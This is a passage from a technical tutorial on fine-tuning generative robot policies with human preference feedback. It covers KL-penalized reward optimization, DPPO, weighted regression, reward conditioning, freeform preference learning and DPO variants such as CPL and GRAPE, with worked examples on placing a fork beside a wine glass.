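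4. **Check how many of the answers were predictable.** Before training on the new answers, record the probability that the reward model gave each one. If it was right about 95% of the time and gave probabilities to match, 50 answers contain only about 14 bits. More random pairs from the same policy would then add little. Train the policy further and ask about its new behaviour, or return to demonstrations if it still fails in unfamiliar positions.

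5. **Consider what the operator can still show.** If the policy already performs as well as the person steering it, more demonstrations will mostly teach it that person's habits. Comparisons are the better choice when people can recognise an improvement that they can't perform.

6. **If the choice is still unclear, try both.** Start from two copies of the same policy. Spend an hour on demonstrations for one and an hour on comparisons for the other, then test both from the same starting positions. With 50 trials each and success rates near 70%, the difference has a standard error of about nine percentage points. A gap of five points is therefore no reason to prefer either, while a gap of 25 points is.

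7. **Repeat the checks after each round of training.** A policy that needed demonstrations of grasping last week may now grasp reliably but put the fork down too hard, and comparisons are then a better use of the next hour.

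## Improving a generative policy with a learned reward

A reward model only scores behaviour, so a separate step has to use those scores to improve the robot's actions. Training the policy to maximise predicted reward risks the reward hacking that Ibarz and colleagues saw with frozen reward models. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

### Reward minus a penalty for change

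Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy, $a$ an action chunk chosen after observation $o$, and $R(o,a)$ its predicted reward. The standard objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[R(o,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid o)}{\pi_0(a\mid o)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and grows as the new policy favours chunks that the starting policy rarely produces. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

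This problem has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. At the best policy, the derivative of the objective with respect to each chunk's probability must be zero:

$$R(o,a)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(a\mid o)}{\pi_0(a\mid o)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Solving for $\pi$ gives

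$$\pi^*(a\mid o)\propto\pi_0(a\mid o)\,e^{R(o,a)/\beta}$$

The best policy is therefore the starting policy with each chunk's probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the starting policy moves the fork past the left side of the wine glass 90% of the time and past the right side 10% of the time. Annotators prefer the right, and the reward model gives 1 for passing on the right and 0 for the left.

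| $\beta$ | Multiplier for passing right | New probability of passing right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 86% |

In the last row, the right gets $0.1\times54.6=5.46$ and the left keeps 0.9, so the right's share is $5.46/6.36$, or 86%.

In practice, training often subtracts the penalty from the reward of each action, as *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes. The adjusted reward is $R-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$. At the 86% solution, passing on the right earns $1-0.54=0.46$. Passing on the left earns no reward, but the new policy does it less often than the old one, so the penalty is negative and subtracting it adds 0.46. Both sides have the same adjusted reward, so the policy gains nothing by shifting further.

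Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Because comparisons determine the scale of the reward only loosely, a value of $\beta$ that works with one reward model may be far too large or too small for another, unless both use the same rescaling.

A small $\beta$ also magnifies the reward model's errors. If the model scores a chunk 0.5 too high, the error multiplies the odds of that chunk by 1.6 at $\beta=1$ and by 7.4 at $\beta=0.25$.

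No value of $\beta$ can introduce behaviour that the starting policy never produces, because a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied by any number. If the starting policy passed on the right in 0.1% of attempts, $\beta=0.25$ would raise this to only 5%. A few demonstrations of passing on the right would help far more than a weaker penalty.

When the robot makes a series of decisions, the advantage usually replaces the reward in this formula, as in Amin and colleagues' version. An action's advantage is how much more total reward it is expected to bring than the policy's average from the same observation.

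### Treating each denoising step as a decision

Policy gradient methods run the policy and raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. This requires the gradient of the log-probability of an action chunk with respect to the network's parameters, which takes a lot of computation for a diffusion policy.

Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, got round this by treating every denoising step as a decision of its own. Researchers had already fine-tuned image generators in this way. If the policy uses ten denoising steps, choosing one action chunk becomes ten decisions. At each of them, the policy sees the observation and the noisy chunk $a^k$ and chooses the slightly cleaner chunk $a^{k-1}$. The reward is zero until the last step, when the robot executes the finished chunk. Each choice comes from a Gaussian, so its log-probability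 has a simple formula, and the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\hat A_t\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(a_t^{k-1}\mid a_t^k,o_t)\Big]$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage of the chunk chosen at time $t$. For example, suppose that at one denoising step the network's mean is 0.20 and random noise moves the sample to 0.25. If the finished chunk does better than expected, the update moves the mean towards 0.25. If it does worse, the update moves the mean away.

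The method, DPPO, applies proximal policy optimization (PPO) to these decisions. PPO is a standard policy gradient algorithm that removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set percentage in one update. Some earlier researchers had expected policy gradients to work badly with diffusion policies, because the denoising steps make the chain of decisions much longer. Ren and colleagues found three choices useful:

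- **Tuning only the last denoising steps.** On simulated manipulation tasks with exact object positions, they pretrained with 20 steps and tuned the last ten. This saved time and memory without lowering the final success rate.
- **Keeping some noise in every step.** The usual schedule reduces the noise almost to zero at the end, which leaves the robot with little variety to learn from.
- **Giving less weight to the noisiest steps**, which have a less direct effect on the finished chunk.

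Tuning only the last denoising steps may work poorly when annotators want a different route. In the glass example, the side is nearly settled early in sampling, so the last steps can refine the path but can't easily switch it. Ren and colleagues' results on an obstacle course, where the reward required one of two demonstrated routes, are consistent with this. DPPO learned faster there than the Gaussian and mixture policies, as long as it tuned enough of the denoising steps.

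On Transport, a difficult simulated task for two arms, DPPO succeeded more than 90% of the time when given object positions. It also learned the task well from camera images, while a Gaussian policy stayed at its initial 0%. A policy trained with DPPO to assemble furniture in simulation succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts on a real arm without further training. All these experiments used the true outcome of the task as the reward, so they show that the optimiser works but don't test it with a reward learned from people.

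DPPO also needs a lot of interaction with the environment. On one simulated walking task, methods that reuse old data learned from far fewer steps, and DPPO's speed on other tasks depended on running many simulations in parallel. *OGPO* (2026) is a more recent attempt to fine-tune whole generative policies with less data.

Flow-matching policies need an extra change because their Euler steps contain no randomness. Training has to add noise to each step so that there is a Gaussian probability to raise or lower. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a prominent family of methods that add this noise has mainly been used on image generators, with reward models built from people's preferences between pictures. Amin and colleagues consider policy gradients hard to scale to large flow-based robot policies, and report that their own supervised method clearly outperformed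 a policy-gradient method.

### A diffusion policy and 1,024 comparisons

Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *FDPP*, combined the denoising method with a reward learned from comparisons. They started with diffusion policies that could already do two simulated tasks and added preferences that the demonstrations had not followed:

1. The starting policy runs in simulation and records what happens.
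2. An annotator compares 1,024 pairs of single moments from those recordings.
3. A reward model learns from the answers through the Bradley–Terry model.
4. PPO tunes the policy's denoising steps to earn more of the predicted reward, minus a KL penalty.

The KL divergence between two diffusion policies has no simple formula, so Chen and colleagues penalise an upper bound on it. They add up the divergences between the old and new policies at every denoising step. Each is a divergence between two Gaussians with the same spread, which is just the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$. (The paper prints this term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which would reward the policy for moving away. It needs a minus sign to work as described.)

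| Task | Preference | Before tuning | After tuning | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Stay out of one corner | 0% of runs avoid it | 100% avoid it | 98% → 90% |
| Stacking blocks | Centre the top block | 3.9 cm off centre | 0.9 cm | 88% → 92% |
| Stacking blocks | Line up the edges | 33° out of line | 21° | 88% → 96% |

The Push-T figures are presumably the share of runs that stayed out of the corner. The paper describes them as the share that entered it, but that would mean fine-tuning had the opposite of its intended effect.

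Avoiding the corner made Push-T harder. The average run took 120 steps instead of 58 because the robot had to go round it, and success fell by eight points. In stacking, a centred and well-aligned block is also a stable one, so satisfying the preferences also helped with the task.

The effect of the KL penalty is clearest in Push-T. With a large weight, the policy barely changed and kept entering the corner. With a small weight, it followed the preference but became much worse at moving the block. The learned reward depended only on the robot's position, so the penalty was the only part of the objective that preserved the policy's ability to get the block to the target. In stacking, the effect of the penalty's weight was less regular.

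At the speed of the Atari annotators, giving 1,024 answers would take about 80 minutes. Each preference was a simple geometric rule that a program could have checked, so the annotator's answers were probably more consistent than answers about whether a table is well laid would be. Chen and colleagues list real-robot experiments as future work.

On a real robot, the amount of practice that policy gradients need is a bigger obstacle than the labelling. In *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues taught a drone to fly loops from 1,000 human comparisons, without demonstrations or a generative policy. They trained the policy in simulation, in runs of up to 30 million steps, and then transferred it to a real drone. A robot arm that acts ten times a second would need about five weeks of continuous movement to collect that many steps.

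### Learning from scores without policy gradients

Weighted regression uses the exponential solution directly. Instead of searching for a better policy by trial and error, it repeats behaviour cloning on existing data and gives the better examples more weight:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i e^{R_i/\beta}\,\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$$

Here $R_i$ is the predicted reward of example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the standard diffusion or flow-matching loss. The method doesn't require computing the likelihood of a chunk or running the robot again. If 90 demonstrations pass the glass on the left and ten pass it on the right, then with $\beta=0.25$ those ten get 86% of the total weight. A policy that fits the weighted data will pass on the right 86% of the time, which matches the formula.

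The drawback is that most of the data then gets very little weight. By a standard measure, the 100 weighted demonstrations are about as informative as 14 equally weighted ones. At $\beta=1$ they are equivalent to 84, but the policy still passes on the right only 23% of the time. Filtered cloning is the extreme case, because it keeps only the successful attempts.

Repeating the procedure on the policy's own output brings back the problem that the KL penalty was meant to solve. Each round reweights the previous round's result, so four rounds at $\beta=1$ have the same effect as one round at $\beta=0.25$, and after ten rounds the policy passes on the left less than once in 2,000 attempts. *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (2025) shows that a flow model trained this way can collapse onto its highest-scoring output. The paper counters this by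 penalizing distance from the original pretrained model, which stays fixed from round to round.

A reward-conditioned policy is trained on all the data at full weight. It receives each attempt's score as an extra input, so it learns what low-scoring and high-scoring behaviour look like. When the robot runs, the user sets this input to a high score. In the glass example, the policy would learn that a score of 1 goes with passing on the right and 0 with passing on the left. The 90 left-hand demonstrations would still teach it how to grip and carry a fork.

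Amin and colleagues train π*0.6 this way. A separate network estimates how many steps remain until success, and these estimates are used to label each action as better than average or not. The policy takes the label as part of its input, and on the robot the label is always "better than average". The rewards depend on whether each attempt succeeded and how long it took, rather than on comparisons.

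The requested score has to stay near the scores in the training data. If the best attempt scored 2, requesting 10 gives the policy an input unlike any in that data, and its behaviour may become unpredictable.

### Letting annotators name what they are judging

A single overall preference between two attempts can hide the fact that each is better by a different standard. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that serves toast. In one attempt, it grips the toast with its bare fingers, which is unhygienic. In the other, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. An annotator who has to pick an overall winner may choose either.

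Their method, Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), asks for a separate choice on each standard, or axis:

1. The annotator watches two complete attempts side by side and picks the better one on each axis, such as speed, hygiene or smoothness. "Equal" is also an option, but training ignores those answers.
2. One reward model learns all the axes. It is a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that receives the camera images and the question "What is the score for…?", followed by the name of the axis.
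3. The reward model scores every recorded attempt on a chosen set of axes. The program rescales each axis to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.
4. The flow-matching policy π0.5 trains on all the attempts, with the scores written into its instruction. For toast, an instruction might include a speed of 0.5 and a hygiene score of −2.1.
5. The robot runs the policy with high scores in the instruction, and the new attempts go back to the annotator.

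If an annotator judges attempts $A$ and $B$ on axes $l_1,\dots,l_K$, and $W_k$ and $L_k$ are the winner and loser on axis $l_k$, the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss added up over the axes:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(W_k\mid l_k)-r(L_k\mid l_k))}}$$

Because the axes are phrases rather than fixed categories, the model can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean nearly the same thing. In the toast task, annotators chose their own words and made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs, using 41 different labels. In the other real tasks, the researchers set the axes in advance.

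Torne and colleagues ran each method 20 times on each of four real tasks. The "Overall preference" method uses the same reward-conditioned training as FPL, but with a single score. A second version of this method used extra comparisons to make up for getting only one answer per pair.

| Method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
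| Filtered cloning | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preference, same pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preference, extra comparisons | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| FPL | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

FPL averages 38 points more than filtered cloning, the next best method. The cube task slightly favors FPL because the user has to tell the robot which of three bowls to use, and the other methods have no reliable way to receive that choice. Excluding that task, the gap is 33 points. With 20 attempts each, luck could explain part of FPL's 25-point lead over the better version of overall preference in folding shorts, but not its 60-point lead on toast.

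An annotator who has watched two videos can judge them on several axes, so each label takes less time than a separate overall comparison. Torne and colleagues describe labelling as about 50% faster per label, and their detailed figure is 1.85 times as fast. Even so, a toast pair with five labels would take about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one overall question. The number of labels for shorts was not fully matched either. Matching ten axes for 239 pairs would have required about 2,390 overall comparisons. The researchers collected 1,336, which already took more time than the FPL labels.

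#### Where the gain came from

The simulated tasks help separate the benefit of naming axes from the benefit of reward conditioning. In object rearrangement, the robot must put bread and then a can into the right boxes without dropping either. FPL succeeded in 84% of attempts, and training on the same number of overall comparisons succeeded in 79%, a difference well within the error across three training runs. Weighted regression, which used FPL's reward model with the axis scores averaged, succeeded in only 18%.

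Most of FPL's advantage in this task therefore came from how the policy used the scores. The 18% comes from one set-up with only 70 labelled pairs and an unreported weighting strength, so a better-tuned version might do better. Weighted regression also discards which axis an attempt did well on, while the conditioned policy receives every score separately. Naming the axes mattered much more on real toast, where FPL reached 70% and overall preference reached at most 10%.

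Keeping the axes separate also let the policy combine behaviours that never appeared together in the demonstrations. In another simulated task, the robot places a nut on one of two pegs. The demonstrations included fast placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. When asked for high speed and the right peg, FPL took about 253 steps, compared with 392 for a policy trained on overall preferences with matching labels. When the researchers then asked for the left peg, FPL succeeded every time without retraining. The overall-preference policy remained slow, but it also switched successfully in 96% of attempts, even though the paper describes only FPL as steerable.

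Annotators' standards changed as the robot improved. In the early rounds of folding shorts, they mostly judged whether each fold happened, and later they judged wrinkles and alignment. However, a policy can only follow scoring axes that were in its training instructions, and someone has to choose which scores to request.

### Peeling with a knife

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Peel with a Knife*, used weighted regression on a real robot arm that peels fruit and vegetables. Their feedback came from one expert, who sorted each short segment of a peel into one of six thickness categories and gave each whole peel a score from 0 to 9. They describe these ratings as human preference, although the expert did not compare attempts.

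The starting policy was a diffusion policy trained on 150 strokes for apples and 200 for potatoes, with camera images and force readings as input. A reward model learned to predict the expert's ratings. On peels it had not seen, it ordered more than 90% of pairs correctly.

Lin and colleagues then froze the diffusion policy and trained a small residual network to correct its actions:

$$a_{\text{final}}=a_{\text{base}}+a_{\text{res}}$$

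The residual network learned from the same demonstrations, with more weight on the highly rated steps. A penalty on the squared size of its correction kept the corrected policy close to the starting policy. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, this penalty is the same as a KL penalty.

| Method | Apple success | Apple score | Potato success | Potato score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
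| Residual correction | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |
| Tuning the starting policy directly | 0% | 1.2 | 40% | 3.0 |
| Keeping only high-reward steps | 0% | 1.0 | 80% | 5.2 |
| Thickness ratings only | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
| Overall ratings only | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |

Each success rate comes from five trials, so the correction added two successes with apples and one with potatoes. The 95% intervals for apples overlap, running from 23% to 88% before the correction and from 57% to 100% after. The average scores are stronger evidence of improvement than the success rates, since the average apple peel went from barely acceptable to good. Tuning the whole policy on the same weighted data left it unable to peel apples, probably because 150 strokes are too few to relearn careful contact with the surface.

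### Choosing a method

The answer depends mainly on how much the robot can practise and whether users will want to change its behaviour later.

| Method | New robot time | Main risk in training | Steering afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on denoising steps | Very high, usually in simulation | Exploiting errors in the reward model | Needs retraining |
| Weighted regression | None for one round | A few examples dominate | Needs retraining |
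| Weighted residual correction | None for one round | Can make only limited changes | Needs retraining |
| Reward conditioning | None for one round, 128 to 400 attempts per task in FPL's real experiments | Requests outside the range of the data | Change the requested scores |

If a good simulator exists, policy gradients can search for behaviour better than anything in the recordings. Without one, reward conditioning is a more natural place to start on a real robot. FPL's 128 to 400 attempts would take about two to seven hours if each took a minute, including the reset. Weighted regression is simpler, and the peeling results suggest combining it with a frozen starting policy when data are scarce and the behaviour needs only small corrections.

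All these methods retrain at least part of the policy. Tang and colleagues instead apply guidance at sampling time, which leaves the policy unchanged. Direct preference optimization does not use a separate reward model.

### Signs of a penalty that is too weak or too strong

The best value of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward and has to be found by trial and error. It is safer to rescale the reward, start with a strong penalty and weaken it in steps, testing the robot at each setting.

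If the penalty is too weak, the first sign is usually a gap between predicted reward and task success. In Push-T, the policy would score ever higher for avoiding the corner while the block stopped short of its target. Movements may also become jerky. Ren and colleagues' Gaussian furniture policy reached 88% success in simulation after fine-tuning, but on the real arm it moved erratically and never succeeded. Adding a cloning loss to keep it close to the starting policy lowered success in simulation to 53% but raised it to 50% on the real arm.

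Loss of variety is harder to notice because the KL penalty does little to prevent it. If the starting policy passes the glass equally often on either side and the new one passes on the right 99% of the time, the KL divergence is only 0.64. Swapping the two policies gives the opposite divergence, which is 1.61 and grows without limit as the left-hand route disappears. *ARMOR* (2026) found the same pattern in language models, which narrowed onto a few shortcuts under standard penalties while the opposite divergence rose sharply. For a robot, plotting sampled chunks before and after training can also reveal this narrowing.

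If the penalty is too strong, the predicted reward hardly rises and annotators can't tell the new behaviour from the old. *ARMOR* reports that an extreme penalty discourages all changes, useful or not.

The KL divergence can be large even when behaviour has changed little. Cloned policies can become overconfident, with almost no spread around their preferred action. If a Gaussian policy has a standard deviation of 1 cm, moving its mean by 1 cm gives a divergence of 0.5, but with a standard deviation of 1 mm the same move gives 50. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this by shrinking the spread of a cloned policy while keeping its average actions fixed. The penalty and the training updates became very large, and learning slowed or became unstable. Setting a minimum standard deviation addresses the cause more directly than changing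 $\beta$. Ren and colleagues do something similar in DPPO, where they keep the standard deviation at or above 0.1 when they compute a denoising step's probability.

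## Training the policy directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons by supervised learning, without a reward model or trial and error. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2023. The best policy under a KL penalty is $\pi^*\propto\pi_0e^{R/\beta}$, which gives the policy for a known reward. DPO inverts this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy.

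### Solving for the reward

Let $Z(o)$ be the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, so that $\pi^*(a\mid o)=\pi_0(a\mid o)\,e^{R(o,a)/\beta}/Z(o)$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$R(o,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid o)}{\pi_0(a\mid o)}+\beta\log Z(o)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. If the annotator compares actions $A$ and $B$ from the same observation, $\beta\log Z(o)$ appears in both and cancels. DPO then puts the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$. The difference in reward becomes a margin $m$, and the usual cross-entropy loss depends on nothing else:

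$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A\mid o)}{\pi_0(A\mid o)}-\log\frac{\pi(B\mid o)}{\pi_0(B\mid o)}\right],\qquad P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},\qquad \mathcal L=\log(1+e^{-m})$$

Here $A$ is the preferred action. Each logarithm in the brackets is a log-ratio, which is positive if the new policy makes the action more likely than the starting policy did. Training begins with $\pi=\pi_0$, so every log-ratio is zero, the predicted probability that $A$ is preferred is 50%, and the loss is 0.69.

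We can check this with the earlier wine glass example. With $\beta=0.25$ and a reward of 1 for passing on the right, the best policy raised the probability of that route from 10% to 86%. The log-ratios are 2.15 for the right and −1.85 for the left. Their difference is 4, and multiplying it by 0.25 gives the reward difference of 1.

### From single actions to clips

Annotators usually compare clips, and two clips soon pass through different observations, so the constants no longer cancel. Joey Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues solved this in 2023 with contrastive preference learning (CPL). In a task with many steps, the expected total of future reward, $Q^*(o,a)$, takes the place of $R$. The constant $\beta\log Z(o)$ then equals $V^*(o)$, the best total of reward minus penalty that any policy can expect from that observation. Subtracting it leaves the advantage:

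$$A^*(o,a)=Q^*(o,a)-V^*(o)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid o)}{\pi_0(a\mid o)}$$

No constant remains, so advantages from different observations can go into one sum. The score of a clip is

$$S=\sum_t\gamma^t\,\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid o_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid o_t)}$$

where the discount $\gamma$ is at most 1 and gives later steps slightly less weight. The margin between two clips is the difference between their scores, and the loss is the same as before.

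CPL therefore assumes that people judge how close each action comes to the best one available, rather than how much reward the clip contains. Suppose the arm moves towards the fork's place in one clip and away from it in another, but the fork doesn't reach its place in either. If only a finished setting earns reward, both clips earn zero, so an annotator who judges by reward would have to guess, while one who judges by advantage would pick the first. CPL's assumption is often more realistic, but it requires the annotator to know what a very good policy could still do from each position.

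The same score can also be trained on labels that don't come in pairs. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, combine comparisons with a label of "safe" or "unsafe" for each clip. Their safety loss raises the scores of safe clips above the average score and lowers those of unsafe clips below it, and training treats safety as a constraint on the preference loss. They argue that learning separate reward and cost models is riskier in long tasks, where the errors of both accumulate. They report better results than earlier methods on simulated control tasks, with both synthetic and real human labels.

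### Getting round the likelihood

DPO and CPL need the probability of each action, which takes a lot of computation with diffusion and flow policies. Researchers have replaced it in several ways.

#### Adding up the denoising steps

Vatsa and colleagues treat each denoising step as a decision, as DPPO does, and score the whole path from noise to chunk:

$$m=\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_\theta(A^{k-1}\mid A^k,o)}{p_0(A^{k-1}\mid A^k,o)}-\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_\theta(B^{k-1}\mid B^k,o)}{p_0(B^{k-1}\mid B^k,o)}$$

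Each factor is a Gaussian, so when the spread $\sigma$ is fixed, its log-ratio measures how much closer the new mean is to the recorded sample. For example, with $\sigma = 0.1$, if the starting policy's mean is 0.10 from the sample and the new mean is 0.063 from it, the log-ratio is $(0.10^2-0.063^2)/(2\times0.1^2)\approx0.3$.

Suppose a policy has two denoising steps and $\beta=1$. The preferred action has log-ratios of 0.3 and 0.1, and the rejected action has −0.2 and 0. The sums are 0.4 and −0.2, so the margin is 0.6. The predicted probability of the observed preference is $1/(1+e^{-0.6})$, or 65%, and the loss is 0.44. Training raises the first sum and lowers the second, though less strongly as the predicted probability approaches 100%.

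Vatsa and colleagues tested this on five simulated manipulation tasks that the starting policy could do in more than one way. They chose one way of doing each task as preferred, collected attempts of both kinds and paired every preferred attempt with every non-preferred one, so no person judged the pairs. In an obstacle-avoidance task, the share of runs passing on the preferred side rose from 20% to 88%, and success rose from 78% to 88%. In a task of pushing blocks to matching targets, the preferred arrangement rose from 20% to 68% of runs, while success fell from 58% to 53%. In a sorting task, the preferred share rose only from 23% to 38%. These figures come from a variant of DPO that the researchers designed to handle mistaken labels, but the ordinary DPO loss did about as well when the labels were correct.

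Ten pairs were enough to reach 76% on the pushing task. Choosing between two routes that the policy can already follow takes little information, especially if every label is correct.

#### Using a bound

Demonstrations have no denoising path to score. A substitute comes from the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, which is closely related to a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Let $E_\theta(A)$ be the new network's average squared error in predicting the noise added to chunk $A$, and let $E_0(A)$ be the starting network's error. The margin becomes

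$$m=\beta\big[(E_0(A)-E_\theta(A))-(E_0(B)-E_\theta(B))\big]$$

Bram Wallace and colleagues introduced this version, Diffusion-DPO, for image generators in 2023. If, for example, the error falls from 0.50 to 0.44 on the preferred chunk and rises from 0.50 to 0.54 on the other, the gap is 0.10. With $\beta=10$ the margin is 1, so the predicted probability of the preference is 73%.

*Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024) trains a policy by behaviour cloning, then applies this approximate form of DPO. It adds a forward KL penalty, which is averaged over the reference behaviour rather than the new policy's, to keep the policy from producing actions unlike those in its data.

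The approximation can bias the margin, and more data won't remove the bias. Lower bounds on two log-likelihoods don't give a bound on their difference, so the margin is wrong if the bound is looser for one chunk than for the other. Vatsa and colleagues give this bias as a reason to prefer the path method. The bound is still more practical when the preferred examples are demonstrations.

#### Moving actions instead of scoring them

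*Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* (2024) avoids the likelihood altogether. Its method, Preference Flow Matching (PFM), trains a second flow that starts from rejected actions instead of random noise and ends at preferred ones. For a rejected chunk $B$ and a preferred chunk $A$ from the same observation, it trains a network on

$$x_t=(1-t)B+tA,\qquad \text{target velocity}=A-B$$

with a little noise added to $x_t$. When the robot runs, the starting policy produces a chunk as usual and the second flow moves it towards what annotators preferred. The starting policy stays unchanged, so the method also works if the user can sample from a policy but can't retrain it.

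The learned flow is trained to match the distribution of winning actions, which limits how much one round can change the policy. Suppose the starting policy passes the glass on the left 90% of the time, and annotators always prefer the right but choose at random when both actions pass on the same side. An action that passes on the left can win only against another that does the same, so 81% of the winners still pass on the left. A second round with fresh comparisons reduces this to 66%, and a third to 43%.

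DPO behaves very differently with the same answers. If the right-hand route wins every time, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and the probability of the left-hand route shrinks towards zero whatever the value of $\beta$. That would be appropriate if people never preferred the left. But if they prefer the right 90% of the time, there is a 59% chance that all five answers will favour it, and DPO treats both cases the same way. PFM is less sensitive to such chance results, but it needs several rounds to make a large change.

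On 12 datasets of simulated walking robots, a program with access to the true reward supplied the comparisons. The average normalised score was 60.0 for the cloned starting policy, 62.5 for DPO and 63.1 for PFM. Results varied too much between runs to rank DPO and PFM. PFM gained most where the data came from mediocre policies and scored slightly below DPO on expert data. One cause is that the flow trains on rejected actions but receives the starting policy's ordinary actions when it runs. If that policy is already nearly optimal, few of its actions resemble the rejected ones. On one expert dataset, starting from truly rejected actions gave the best result, but a running robot has no annotator to identify them.

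### Which actions deserve the credit

Training a policy directly on comparisons has the same credit assignment problem as training a reward model, because each comparison ranks whole attempts rather than individual actions. If the preferred attempt at laying the fork includes four seconds of fumbling, about 40 of its 300 actions may be worse than those in the rejected attempt.

Vatsa and colleagues split each trajectory comparison into one comparison per step and label the preferred trajectory's action as better at every step. They describe this as an assumption that makes labelling practical. The split also pairs actions that may have little to do with each other. Ten seconds in, the robot may be carrying a fork in one trajectory and still trying to pick it up in the other.

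The alternative, used by CPL, is to add up the log-ratios first and then make a single comparison. A three-step example shows the difference. Suppose the policy already favours the winner's actions at two steps, with a margin of 1 at each. At the third step the winner made a mistake, and the policy rightly favours the loser's action, with a margin of −0.5. The loss pushes on a margin with a strength of 1 minus the predicted probability.

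| | Margin | Push if each step is a comparison | Push if the steps are summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good step | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Good step | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Fumble | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

When steps are compared separately, training pushes the policy most strongly towards the fumble, because that is where the policy disagrees with the label. Summing over the steps removes this emphasis, but training still raises the probability of the fumble as much as that of the good steps. The policy can learn to avoid fumbling only from other pairs in which the losing side fumbles.

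Summing over a long trajectory can also bring the loss close to zero when the behaviour has hardly changed. If training makes every action of a 300-step winner 1% likelier and every action of the loser 1% less likely, the margin at $\beta=1$ is already about 6, and the predicted probability that the winner is preferred is 99.8%. Long trajectories therefore need a smaller $\beta$ than short clips.

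#### Whole trajectories for a vision-language-action model

*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the summed loss to OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters. OpenVLA outputs action tokens, so its likelihoods can be computed exactly. *GRAPE* treats the whole trajectory as a single choice by the policy, which is strictly correct only if the actions fully determine what happens.

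No person compared the trajectories. The procedure ranks them automatically and repeats after each round of training:

1. The policy attempts each task many times.
2. A vision-language model divides the task into stages and marks key points on the objects. A language model writes a cost function for each stage, such as a cost for coming close to an obstacle.
3. A program combines these costs with the attempt's success or failure and its log-probability under the current policy.
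4. For each task, the program pairs the best few attempts with the worst few, and the policy trains on the pairs.

GRAPE succeeded in 50.3% of attempts on a real arm, across 30 tasks that included unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and instructions. OpenVLA succeeded in 39.3% when trained with step-by-step DPO and in 32.3% after supervised training alone. The percentages are consistent with 300 attempts per method. If that is the number, chance is unlikely to explain the 11-point gap between GRAPE and step-by-step DPO. This is some of the clearest evidence for judging whole trajectories, although it comes from one model and one automatic ranking method.

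Both the ranking and the loss affected performance. In simulation, supervised training alone succeeded just under 30% of the time. Training on pairs of a random success and a random failure raised this to 35%, and using the full ranking raised it to 43%. Changing the costs to put more weight on avoiding collisions reduced the collision rate on the real robot from 53% to 30% and raised the success rate from 35% to 54%. The quality of these costs depends on how well the language model predicts what people want, and they would probably not include a preference for the fork to land quietly.

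Later methods for vision-language-action models, such as Wu and colleagues' FlowPRO, cannot use GRAPE's exact likelihoods when the policy generates actions by flow matching. Action Preference Optimization takes its training signal from human interventions instead of automatic ranking.

### When the preferred action also becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it decreases when the preferred action becomes more likely, or when both actions become less likely but the rejected action's probability drops by a larger factor. In this example, the preferred action passes the glass on the right with a wide gap, the rejected action passes close to it on the left, and $\beta$ is 1.

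| | Starting policy | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide on the right (preferred) | 40.0% | 59.7% | 24.3% |
| Close on the left (rejected) | 40.0% | 32.7% | 5.4% |
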